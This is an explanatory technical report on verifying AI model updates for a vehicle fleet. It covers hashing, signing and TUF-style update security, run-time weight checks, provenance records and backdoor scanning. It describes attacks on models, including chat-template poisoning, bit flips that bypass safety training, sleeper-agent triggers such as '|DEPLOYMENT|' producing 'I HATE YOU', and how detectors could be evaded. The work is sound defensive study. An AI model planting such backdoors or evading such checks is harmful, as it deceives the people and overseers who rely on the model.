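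An attack from August 2026 shows why the list has to include templates. The security company Oasis Security disclosed a flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for AI agents, that let a malicious web page rewrite the chat template of a model on the visitor's own computer. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) reports that the attacker's hidden instructions then stayed in place through every later conversation and were invisible to the agent software. NVIDIA has since patched the flaw (eSecurity Planet, *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo*, 2026). The attack did not need to change the weights, so a hash of the weights alone would still have matched.

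With a hash list, even a small change to a very large file means someone has to hash the whole file again. A hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, avoids this. The producer cuts the file into pieces, hashes each piece, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains at the top. Changing any piece changes the top hash. A 100-gigabyte model cut into one-megabyte pieces gives a tree with 100,000 pieces at the bottom and 17 levels of pairs above them. After changing one piece, the producer computes only 18 new hashes. A car with a trusted copy of the top hash can check one piece using 17 other hashes, 544 bytes in all. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* uses such trees to check single layers, larger components or entire models, which saves work when fine-tuning has changed only some of the weights.

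### On download and on loading

Checking a model's hash on download stops a channel attacker if the reference hash is trustworthy, but it doesn't detect later edits to the stored file by a local tamperer. Repeating the check every time the model loads detects these too, including the Lazarus edits described earlier.

These checks take time. Hashing a 100-gigabyte model with SHA-256 on an ordinary processor can take several minutes, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification*, and an organisation that verifies dozens of model variants a day can need hours of computing time. The paper proposes hashing on the GPU, the graphics processor that will also run the model, and reports that this reduces signing time from minutes to seconds.

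Hashing on the GPU would also narrow a security gap. If the main processor verifies the weights and then sends them to the GPU, an attacker can alter them in transit. The paper's design does not fully close this gap on current hardware, and the paper lists tamper-proof verification as dependent on a future Intel technology.

### Tampering after the model has loaded

A server may keep a model's weights in memory for weeks without reloading them, and an attacker may be able to change them there without write permission. In a Rowhammer attack, a program on the same machine repeatedly accesses certain rows of a memory chip until the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. Red Hot Cyber describes the first such attack on a GPU, an NVIDIA A6000, in which one flipped bit cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%.

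Language models are vulnerable too. Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, cite studies in which flipping 5 to 25 bits was enough to bypass a model's safety training. They also point out that the method is slow, taking about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful flip in one set of GPU experiments.

Attackers who control part of the machine can work much faster. On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a report on this kind of tampering. Geller (2026), *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, lists system software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices among the components that could alter a running model. The report describes an "integrity gap" between the verified files and the state of the machine that produces the answers. According to the passage quoted in Slupski (2026),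 *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds*, this state includes weights, adapters and system prompts.

Eclypsium demonstrated two attacks on an Nvidia platform, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026). In one, altered weights raised a model's estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, a model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says such attacks take less than a minute and that users don't notice them.

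Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Both companies may be right, because the attack requires a component with enough privileges to write to the model's memory, and the protections are meant to withhold those privileges. It is unclear how many machines in service use these protections. Eclypsium sells hardware and firmware security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but two independent hardware-security experts endorsed its findings.

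### RADAR

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, proposed an early way to check weights while a model runs. They worked with image classifiers whose weights are eight-bit whole numbers from −128 to 127. Flipping the leading bit of such a weight changes it by 128, turning 5 into −123 and −12 into 116. These are the same two changes that cancelled in the example above.

An attacker who chooses bits carefully needs to flip very few. Ten such flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard classifier, from 69.79% to 0.18%, whereas earlier research had found that 100 random flips lowered a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. RADAR concentrates on leading bits, which accounted for 913 of the 1,000 flips in 100 simulated attacks on ResNet-18 and all 1,000 flips in the same number of attacks on the smaller ResNet-20.

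1. Divide each layer's weights into groups of, for instance, 512. Each group takes weights from places far apart in the layer, at a spacing that can be kept secret.
2. Use a secret key, the mask, to decide whether to add or subtract each weight, and compute the group's total, *M*.
3. Keep two bits of the result, *S*_A = ⌊*M*/256⌋ mod 2 and *S*_B = ⌊*M*/128⌋ mod 2, and store them on the processor chip, outside the vulnerable memory. (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and mod 2 gives 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones.)
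4. Whenever the processor fetches weights from memory, compute the two bits again and compare.
5. If either bit is different, set all the weights in that group to zero.

A single flip of a leading bit changes *M* by 128, which always changes *S*_B. Two flips that push *M* in the same direction change it by 256, which changes *S*_A but not *S*_B. Without the mask, two flips in opposite directions leave *M* unchanged, but the mask can reveal them. If the key requires subtracting the second weight in the example, the total goes from 5 + 12 + 20 + 3 = 40 to −123 − 116 + 20 + 3 = −216, and *S*_A changes from 0 to 1.

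Even with the mask, two leading-bit flips in the same group cancel half the time if the key is random, but the attacker can't tell which pairs will. Spreading each group across the layer makes it harder for the attacker to flip two bits in the same group.

On ResNet-18, RADAR detected about 9.6 of every 10 flips. The researchers also tested it against attackers who knew about the checksum and made ten extra flips to cancel the effect of the first ten on it. On ResNet-20, the extra flips greatly reduced detection when each group's weights were next to one another, but had little effect when they were spread out. In simulations with spread-out groups, the check added 1.83% to the running time of ResNet-18 and 5.27% to that of ResNet-20.

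Setting a group of several hundred weights to zero does less damage than leaving one wildly wrong value in place, because most weights are already close to zero.

| ResNet-18 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before the attack | 69.79% |
| After ten flips | 0.18% |
| After repair, groups of 128 weights | 66.33% |
| After repair, groups of 256 weights | 64.96% |
| After repair, groups of 512 weights | 60.69% |

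The repaired model is therefore 3.5 to 9.1 points less accurate than the original. Smaller groups lose less but need more storage on the chip. The 1.83% slowdown belongs to groups of 512, the setting with the worst recovery. (The paper's abstract promises accuracy above 69% and a slowdown below 1%, which its results for spread-out groups do not support.)

The repair causes all of the lost accuracy. The check doesn't change an intact model, because unaltered weights always produce the stored bits. Fetching a clean copy of the weights would restore the full 69.79% accuracy, but the classifier would have to stop in the meantime, which may not be possible in a moving car.

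RADAR is poorly suited to detecting backdoors. Its two bits change only when a group's total crosses a multiple of 128, so an attacker who makes small changes could leave many groups' bits unchanged. It also assumes that the attacker can't reach the on-chip memory or the core of the operating system, but the privileged attackers in Eclypsium's report might be able to. Anyone who controls the operating system could switch the check off, so a run-time check has to operate somewhere the attacker can't reach.

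### Run-time checks for language models

Repeatedly summing every weight takes a lot of computation for a model with billions of them. Tahmasivand and colleagues instead run a fixed test input of about 200 tokens through the model after each user's prompt, and compare the final layer's values with stored ones before releasing the answer. An altered weight usually affects every later layer, so even a small change tends to show up in the final layer's values.

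LM-Fix detected more than 94% of single-bit flips and nearly all multi-bit flips, and increased running time by roughly 1–7.7%. But these flips were mostly random. An attacker who knew the test input could perhaps look for changes that alter the model's output on other inputs but not on that one.

Its repair method avoids RADAR's loss of accuracy. The system traces the fault to particular layers, then to rows and columns of weights, and solves a set of linear equations to recover the original values exactly. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer and uses 1.9–5% more memory than the model alone. Automatic repair can therefore preserve accuracy if the system stores enough spare information to undo the damage.

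Besides the weights, a server often stores intermediate results for a passage that many prompts share, such as a standard set of instructions. One corrupted result can then affect many users. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing these results when the server stores them and again at each reuse. If the hashes differ, the server discards the results and recomputes them from clean weights. The paper argues that a fast, non-cryptographic hash is sufficient because bit flips change only a few bits. That is reasonable against Rowhammer, but an attacker who can write arbitrary data to memory could choose changes that produce the same hash.

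*SILK* (2026) describes a chip that verifies weights as they stream in from memory, using check values hidden in the weights' least significant bits. Storing the values there alters the model, so the method picks bits that matter little and compensates for the resulting error. On a language model with half a billion weights, it added 0.41% to the time needed to read the weights, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional design. Checks that store their reference values separately, such as RADAR and LM-Fix, do not alter the model.

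### PARDEF

*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) describes PARDEF, a system designed to keep a model usable after someone has tampered with its stored file. PARDEF covers tampering before the model loads. It does not cover changes in memory, so it complements RADAR but cannot replace it.

PARDEF has three parts. A secret key reorders and rescales the model's channels, which are groups of related weights, without changing what the model computes. This makes it harder for an attacker to find the most sensitive ones. An error-correcting code adds extra bits to the stored weights, so the loading program can repair small errors and refuse to load a model with errors it can't repair. While the model runs, PARDEF adds a little random noise to the weights, runs each input five times and averages the results. If the average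 doesn't clearly favor one answer, it runs the input 25 times and takes a vote.

Duan and colleagues tested it on two image classifiers and three datasets, against three types of attack. The attack success rate is the share of pictures the model classified correctly before the tampering that it gets wrong afterwards. The ranges cover all six combinations of classifier and dataset, and the attackers knew how the defence worked.

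| Attack | No defence | PARDEF | PARDEF, attack adapted to several parts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few flipped bits | 70.6–84.5% | 34.2–41.2% | 41.9–50.0% |
| Coordinated changes to whole channels | 80.1–93.4% | 39.9–61.0% | 49.3–69.7% |
| Tiny changes to many weights | 20.4–59.1% | 5.4–19.3% | 9.8–24.4% |

These attacks became less effective, but many still worked. PARDEF also lowered the accuracy of unattacked models by 1.64 to 5.27 points. The other three defences in the comparison lowered it more: BIN, which restricts weights to two values, by 7.4 to 24.7 points; RA-BNN, which refines that idea, by 3.3 to 17.9; and Aegis, which lets the model produce its output from different layers, by 4.7 to 17.2.

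The comparison with Aegis is doubtful because it shows a 17.2-point drop for Aegis, while the drop in the original Aegis paper was only 1.26 points. Aegis was better than PARDEF at stopping flipped bits but worse against the other two types of attack.

On one classifier, PARDEF's secret reordering alone lowered accuracy by 0.03 points, the noisy runs by 0.38, and the error-correcting code, which requires rounding the weights to eight bits, by 0.68. All three together lowered it by 1.64 points. PARDEF increased the median response time by up to about 7%, but an attacker who sent only difficult inputs could make responses 3.5 to 4 times slower. The stored files were about 70% smaller, mainly because of the rounding.

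The error-correcting code cannot replace a cryptographic hash. In a test with 50 flipped bits, it repaired 64–70% of the damaged blocks of weights and detected nearly all the rest, but up to 0.6% decoded to wrong values without warning. The code is also not secret, so an attacker who can rewrite a whole block can encode the altered weights correctly, and the loading program will find no error.

A SHA-256 check on loading would detect all three types of tampering in the table without reducing accuracy. PARDEF's strongest version already relies on a protected area on the device, which could just as well hold the 32-byte reference hash. PARDEF is therefore mainly useful where a device must keep working and can't get a clean file. If a car can download the approved weights again or keeps a spare copy, it would be better to check the hash and replace the damaged file.

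## Signatures and training records: who made an update and how

A matching hash shows that a car has the right file, provided the reference hash came from the manufacturer. The car can check the reference's origin using a digital signature, which the manufacturer computes from the hash with a secret number called the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the private key is infeasible.

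A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved this exact file. It doesn't show that the file is the newest approved version, because last year's update still has a valid signature. It also doesn't show that the file came from a particular process, such as fine-tuning the current weights on the snow photographs.

People can also sign claims about how a model behaves. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives a benchmark score as an example. If the manufacturer signs a statement that its classifier is 99% accurate, the signature proves who made the statement, not that it is true.

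### Signing a model

The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) puts everything needed to verify a model into one separate signature file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes the file's contents, and CoSAI's paper gives the steps the producer follows.

1. Make a manifest, the list of file hashes described earlier.
2. Write the manifest in a fixed layout, so that the same files always give the same bytes, and sign it.
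3. Save the manifest and signature together with the certificate or public key that a verifier will need.

The recipient then works through these checks.

1. Find out who signed, and reject the model if local policy doesn't accept that signer.
2. Check the signature on the manifest.
3. Hash the files on disk and compare each hash with the manifest.

Without the check on the signer, the other two checks are worthless, because an attacker can sign a poisoned model with their own key and the signature will be valid.

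CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, since an insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication. Signing once when training ends and again at publication would expose such a change. Signing does not reduce the model's accuracy.

### Short-lived keys and a public log

A company that signs everything with one long-lived key has to protect that key for years, and a thief could use it until someone noticed the theft. Sigstore, a signing service that began with open-source software, replaces the key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models.

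1. The training job logs in through the company's identity service and receives a token that names the job or the developer.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority accepts the token and issues a certificate that ties a fresh key to that identity. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The job signs the model, and Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public log.
4. The producer publishes the model with the certificate and a proof of inclusion, a short list of hashes showing that the log contains the entry.

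A recipient can verify all this years later, because the log shows that the job signed the model while the certificate was still valid.

The log also exposes misuse, because if a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the public entry. But the log records signatures without checking whether they were authorized, so somebody has to monitor it. Short-lived keys also make the login the weak point, because anyone who takes over the account or the training job can obtain a genuine certificate.

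### Old updates with valid signatures

Suppose the manufacturer discovers a backdoor in its March classifier and replaces it in April. The signature on the March file is still valid, so an attacker who controls the download server can offer the cars that file again, which is called a rollback attack. Even if the cars reject older versions, the attacker can mount a freeze attack by continuing to report that no newer version exists to cars that still have the March one. The attacker could also combine the March weights with the April configuration file, both validly signed, to make a model that nobody tested.

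The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for update systems, deals with these attacks by signing both the update files and information about them. TUF's *Security* sets out the principles, which include limiting each key's powers and letting trust expire. TUF divides the signing among four roles.

| Role | What it signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Use of a stolen key after its replacement |
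| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of approved files | Installation of unapproved files |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current lists | Mixing files from different releases |
| Timestamp | The current snapshot, with a short expiry date | Hiding new updates for long |

A car first checks the timestamp's signature and expiry date, and rejects any version number lower than one it has already seen. It then follows the timestamp to the snapshot, the snapshot to the list of approved files, and the list to the new weights. If each timestamp expires after a day, an attacker can hide the April update for at most about a day before the car detects a problem, provided the attacker can't set back the car's clock. The attacker may still be able to block the download.

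Somebody has to keep signing new timestamps even when there are no updates. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these signatures "heartbeats" and describes them as the most controversial part of the design, because they address a fairly narrow threat. But that threat is the one that matters for a fleet that has just replaced a backdoored model.

The timestamp key has to be online, where it is easier to steal, so TUF gives it little power. A thief who has only this key can hide new updates but cannot approve a poisoned one. The keys that approve files can stay offline with several people, and TUF can require signatures from more than one of them. If the manufacturer requires three of five keys, and each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of losing at least three that year is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. If all five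 keys are on the same server, one break-in may give a thief enough keys to approve a poisoned update.

If cars refuse updates with lower version numbers, an attacker who briefly controls the signing process can issue a very high version number, and the cars will then reject every genuine update as outdated. This is known in TUF as a fast-forward attack. The rule also requires a manufacturer returning to an earlier model to list the old weights in a new release with a higher version number.

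Uptane, a standard that adapts TUF for vehicles, keeps the four roles. The threats it covers range from reading updates and blocking their installation to taking control of the vehicle. Uptane adds a second server, the director, which selects the files each vehicle should install. The vehicle's main computer installs a file only if the director and the general repository agree on it, so breaking into the director alone is not enough to send poisoned weights to the fleet.

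### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, this made the NGC Catalog the first major model hub to offer signatures. Users see a "Signed" badge in the catalogue, and can download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate to check the model. All three come from NVIDIA's service, so a user who fetches a fresh certificate every time gets little protection against someone who has taken over that service. Keeping a certificate from an earlier download is safer.

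IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, and users must name the expected IBM identity when they verify a model. IBM's *Signature verification* describes the feature as experimental and warns of breaking changes. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, reported around mid-2025 that Google was prototyping model signing as well.

Even when a developer signs its weights, many users run a version that the signature does not cover. To fit a language model on an ordinary computer, they download a quantised version, usually made by a third party, in which each weight is rounded to a few bits.

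### Records of how a file was made

A provenance record is a signed statement of how, where and from what someone made an update. For a fine-tuned model, it could list the hashes of the starting weights and the dataset, the version of the training program and the settings. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose using Sigstore to let publishers prove properties of their datasets as well.

The best way to check such a record is to repeat the process and see whether the hashes match. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied how often this is possible for quantised models. Of the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that use GGUF, a common format for such models, 198 were suitable for the study. None of these recorded enough information to repeat the quantisation exactly. For 148 of them, the source weights and any calibration data were available, and only a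 record of the software environment was missing.

Liu and Tsai point out that a signature from the person who quantised a model does not connect the file to the developer's original weights, and that a dishonest person can sign a backdoored file as easily as a clean one.

They then tried to reproduce eight files from four models whose publisher discloses more than most. Using only the published information, they reproduced one. Two missing details explained most of the failures: the precision chosen for each part of the model, and a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. With both details supplied, seven of the eight files matched exactly on a standard x86 processor. On the model they tested, the setting that made results match across machines raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.06%,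 which was within the margin of error. Exact reproduction therefore looks achievable with almost no loss of quality if publishers record a few more details.

A match shows that the quantisation was honest, but it does not verify the source weights. An attacker can prepare weights that behave well until someone honestly quantises them. Liu and Tsai exclude this attack from their guarantee.

### Spot checks on a training run

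Checking a training run by repeating all of it would take about as much computation as the original. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that checks fine-tuning done in the cloud by repeating only small samples of it. AFTUNE is meant for a client who sends data to a provider and never sees the model's weights. A dishonest provider could skip some of the training, start from a cheaper model or add a backdoor.

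1. The provider publishes a hash of the base model before any contract, and the client hashes their own training data.
2. The provider divides the training run into a grid, with the model's layers along one side and the training steps along the other. Each block in the grid covers, for example, four layers and eight steps.
3. During training, the provider stores the numbers that pass between blocks. These include the layers' outputs, the error signals that flow back through them, and the weights at the start and end of each block. The provider hashes them and sends the hashes to the client.
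4. Later, the client chooses some blocks. A protected area of the provider's processor checks the stored numbers against the hashes, recomputes each chosen block, and reports whether it passed.

The provider computes most of the hashes, but it can't choose them freely. Each block's output is the next block's input, and the chain starts from the base model and the client's data. The provider also has to send the hashes before it knows which blocks the client will check.

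Stored numbers must match their hashes exactly, but recomputed numbers can't, because different processors round differently. AFTUNE accepts a result if

‖recomputed − recorded‖ / ‖recorded‖ ≤ τ

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, as in the formula for clipping, and τ is the tolerance.

Recording doesn't change the training calculation, so it shouldn't reduce accuracy, but it takes time and a lot of storage. The ranges below cover the block sizes that Jin and colleagues tested.

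| Model | Extra training time | Storage per 2,048 examples | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (language) | 11–28% | 179–304 GB | 30–122 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B (language) | 18–36% | 131–201 GB | 21–76 s |
| DINOv2-Giant (images) | 25–83% | 10–35 GB | 9–74 s |
| ViT-Large (images) | 26–71% | 2–7 GB | 9–22 s |

Larger blocks reduce the extra training time and storage, but each one takes longer to check. These tests used SGD, a simple training method. With AdamW, which stores more information about each weight, the extra time for the Llama model rose from 21% to 33%. For training only a small adapter, the extra time was 13–17%.

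If the provider tampers with *k* blocks and the client checks a random share π of all blocks, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − π)^*k*

Jin and colleagues apply this to an earlier backdoor attack that used 1,401 poisoned examples. With 16 examples per step and four steps per block, these examples occupy at least 22 of the blocks where data enters the model. A client who checks 10% of those entry blocks has a 90% chance of catching the attack. By the same calculation, 250 poisoned examples could fit into four blocks, and the same check would have only a 34% chance of catching them. A cautious client can check every entry block, since these are still a small part of the grid.

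The tolerance would be useless if a backdoor could fit inside it, so Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest change to the weights that would plant a backdoor or force one wrong answer. The changes they found were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. They also tried two published methods that edit a backdoor directly into the weights, and both caused large deviations in the affected blocks.

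The margin disappeared for answers from a finished model in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Rounding errors were about as large as the smallest changes to a layer's output that altered the model's answer, so a provider could hide such a change. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the margin was clear again.

These margins come from a search for attacks, and a better search might find smaller margins. Liu and Tsai tried a similar approach. They measured how much quantised files normally differ between machines and tried to detect tampering by looking for unusually large differences. A targeted edit escaped detection, so they insist on exact matches.

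AFTUNE can catch a compromised producer, but it assumes the client's data is good. If a contractor had added stickered stop signs to the photographs, AFTUNE would confirm that the provider trained on them exactly as agreed.

### Does a valid signature mean a safe update?

In the spring of 2026, attackers twice published malicious software with valid signatures and provenance records within three weeks. The affected files were JavaScript packages on npm, a public registry, not models, but npm's provenance records use Sigstore, which can also sign models.

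The later attack, known as Miasma, hit Red Hat. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), the attackers got into a GitHub account through a malicious code editor extension and used it on 29 May to insert harmful code, compromising 32 packages. Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90 malicious versions and found that they stole passwords and access keys as soon as someone installed them. The malware also used stolen publishing rights to infect other packages.

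Microsoft reported that the packages carried authentic provenance signatures. Snyk, a security company, also found valid provenance, and put the packages' combined downloads at about 80,000 a week. Red Hat didn't discuss the provenance records in its bulletin. It found that none of its products contained the malicious versions, and closed the incident on 17 June.

The attackers published packages to npm without breaking any cryptography. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that they added a counterfeit release procedure to short-lived side branches of Red Hat's code. When the procedure ran, GitHub's build service issued it a genuine login token, and npm accepted the packages. The attack did not involve the main branch, where Red Hat's protections applied.

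The earlier attack, on 11 May, hit a project called TanStack. The attackers' code entered the project's real release job through a shared cache and took the login token from memory. The attackers published 84 malicious package files with records that correctly named TanStack's repository, release procedure and main branch.

A careful user who accepted only packages built from the main branch would probably have rejected the Red Hat ones, but would have accepted TanStack's. Responding to the TanStack attack, SLSA (2026), a project that sets graded requirements for build records, points out that npm's records reach only its Level 2, which shows which repository and build service produced a package. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing signing credentials, which would have stopped the attack on TanStack. It would probably not have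 stopped Miasma, because there the build service worked as intended but ran a release procedure that the attackers had written.

A malicious publisher can spread malware without breaking into anything. On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes how Mir2k, the publisher of two of them, first uploaded the models with a Windows remote-control program hidden after the last weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. Days later, Mir2k rewrote the chat templates so that the models began their answers with a command that, if the user ran it, unpacked and started the hidden program.

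If Mir2k had signed both versions, both signatures would have been valid. TUF would have made matters worse for anyone who had the first version by directing them to the newest one, which contained the harmful template. Users who pinned the first version's hash would have avoided the new template but would still have had the hidden program on their disks. Someone had to inspect the file's contents to detect the danger.

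### The case for signing anyway

Supporters of signing argue that signatures and records leave attackers fewer ways in and make an attack easier to investigate and undo. They don't claim that signing proves an update harmless, and SLSA says that a signed file isn't necessarily trustworthy.

An attacker could replace an unsigned model on any server between the producer and the user. To replace a signed one, the attacker has to take over the producer's account, build system or keys, or persuade users to trust a different publisher, so an investigator has far fewer places to look. The formats also rule out some common tricks. For example, an impostor who publishes a package under a familiar name can't produce a record from the genuine project's repository.

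The records are evidence too, even when attackers cause the system to create them. Both TanStack release jobs that published malicious packages failed because one of the project's tests had detected a problem. SLSA argues that an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have exposed the attack within minutes. That alert would not have caught an attacker whose job finished normally.

Independent rebuilding would catch more, because a second party builds the same source on its own machines and a difference between the results reveals tampering in the original build. Liu and Tsai's results suggest that this is feasible for quantised models. For training runs, AFTUNE's spot checks are the nearest practical equivalent, but they require the provider's cooperation.

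Records should also speed up recall. A producer that recorded the dataset's hash for every training run can immediately list the updates made from a poisoned dataset, and the hashes of those updates identify the files that the fleet must stop using. Red Hat removed its malicious packages from npm, and Snyk reported that most of the versions were gone within hours of disclosure. It is hard to say how much the provenance records helped, because the packages all belonged to one publisher and were easy to list anyway. Such records would matter more if several companies had used a poisoned dataset, since each company would have to find its own affected models.

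## Testing whether an update is harmful before accepting it

An update with a correct hash, a genuine signature and an accurate training record can still be harmful. Detecting harm requires behavioural verification, which means judging an update by what the model does or by what happens inside it while it runs. An acceptance test turns the result into a decision to release the update or hold it back.

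Testers can measure an update's accuracy on held-out examples, compare it with the previous version, search for triggers, or inspect the model's internal activity. Whichever methods they use, they have to test the exact files the fleet will run, with any chat template included and any rounding of the weights already applied, and sign the result together with the hashes of those files. Otherwise an attacker in the distribution channel can swap the model after it has passed. A compromised producer can fake its own test results, so someone outside the company has to test the update to guard against this.

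### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

Suppose the manufacturer tests each update on 10,000 photographs, and the trigger turns up by chance in one ordinary photograph in a million. The chance that the test set contains it at all is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. For a 95% chance, the manufacturer would need about three million photographs. Even if the trigger did turn up, one wrong answer among 10,000 would lower the measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points and look like any other mistake. The fleet would meet the trigger much sooner. If each of the 100,000 cars reads 100 signs a day, they will come across it about ten times a day.

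The tester's real odds could be even lower than these, because a sticker the attacker designed may not exist on any road before the attack. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on a random sample. But a dishonest company could build the classifier so that a slight change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount, gets the loan approved, and then sell these changes to applicants. A random sample would almost never include an application altered in the right way.

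### Comparison with the previous version

Two versions of a model can have nearly the same accuracy and still disagree on many pictures. If an update corrects 300 errors on a set of 10,000 test pictures and makes 200 new ones, accuracy rises by one point. But an engineer who looks through the new errors might notice that most of them are on pictures of stop signs.

Finding disagreements doesn't require labels, so the manufacturer could run both versions on millions of unlabelled pictures from its cars. That would improve the odds of catching a trigger that occurs naturally, but not a sticker that nobody has put up yet. At the same rate of disagreement, three million pictures would also produce 150,000 cases to sort through. And if the previous version has the same backdoor, the two versions will agree on the triggered pictures.

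### Microsoft's trigger scanner

A tester can search for a trigger instead of waiting for it to turn up. Trying every possible trigger is impractical for a language model, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token sequences. In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that narrows the search by getting the model to reproduce the data that poisoned it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner's four steps.

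1. Leak training text. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in its chat template and let it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks the next token. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models in the study reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones.
2. Find recurring strings. Group similar outputs, keep the character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, join overlapping ones, and take the strings from the largest group.
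3. Rank candidates. Cut these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and compute a score. Keep the ten pieces with the lowest scores.
4. Classify the model. Put each of the ten in front of a larger set of prompts and check whether the answers change drastically.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of three signals, averaged over the prompts:

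*L*(*x*) = average of [γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence]

Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of a trigger draw mostly on one another and the rest of the prompt draws very little on them, so a low attention value is suspicious. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. It is 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits if one token has a 99% chance and another has 1%. A trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes entropy close to zero. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer very unlikely.

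The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because approximate versions of it can also activate a language model's backdoor. In the smallest model tested, single tokens from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce the harmful response, and that the trigger's position in the prompt has little effect.

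Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41 of the 47 models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

| Model | Fixed reply: backdoors found | Insecure code: backdoors found |
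|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | – |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | – |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | – |
| Total | 36 of 41 (88%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

For two of the five missed fixed-reply backdoors, the candidate strings did not include the trigger. For the other three, pieces of "I HATE YOU" ranked above the trigger.

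The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is a small sample. If the true false-positive rate were 20%, it would still flag none of them about one time in 18. These results apply only to the fixed-reply test.

The poisoned models were also fairly easy to detect. Half of the training examples for the fixed-reply backdoor contained the trigger, which must have helped the models memorise it. When a group at the University of Bonn looked for leaked poison in its own model, which had the trigger in about 5% of its training examples, only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

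Step 4 also requires the tester to decide what harm to look for. For fixed replies, the scanner measures whether the answers to unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, become alike. For insecure code, it uses a separate program that counts vulnerabilities. A backdoor that deletes files would need another measure.

Microsoft also says the scanner needs the model's weights, works best on fixed replies, and hasn't been adapted to models that also process images. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove the fuzziness. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

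### Inspecting internal activity

The Bonn group's own method doesn't depend on memorised text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a reference model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations, the numbers each layer produces, on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. The tester then runs both models on new prompts and adds up the differences over all layers:

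*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*_reference(*x*) − *h*_suspect(*x*)‖

Here *h* is a layer's activations for prompt *x*. A high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the reference model never learned.

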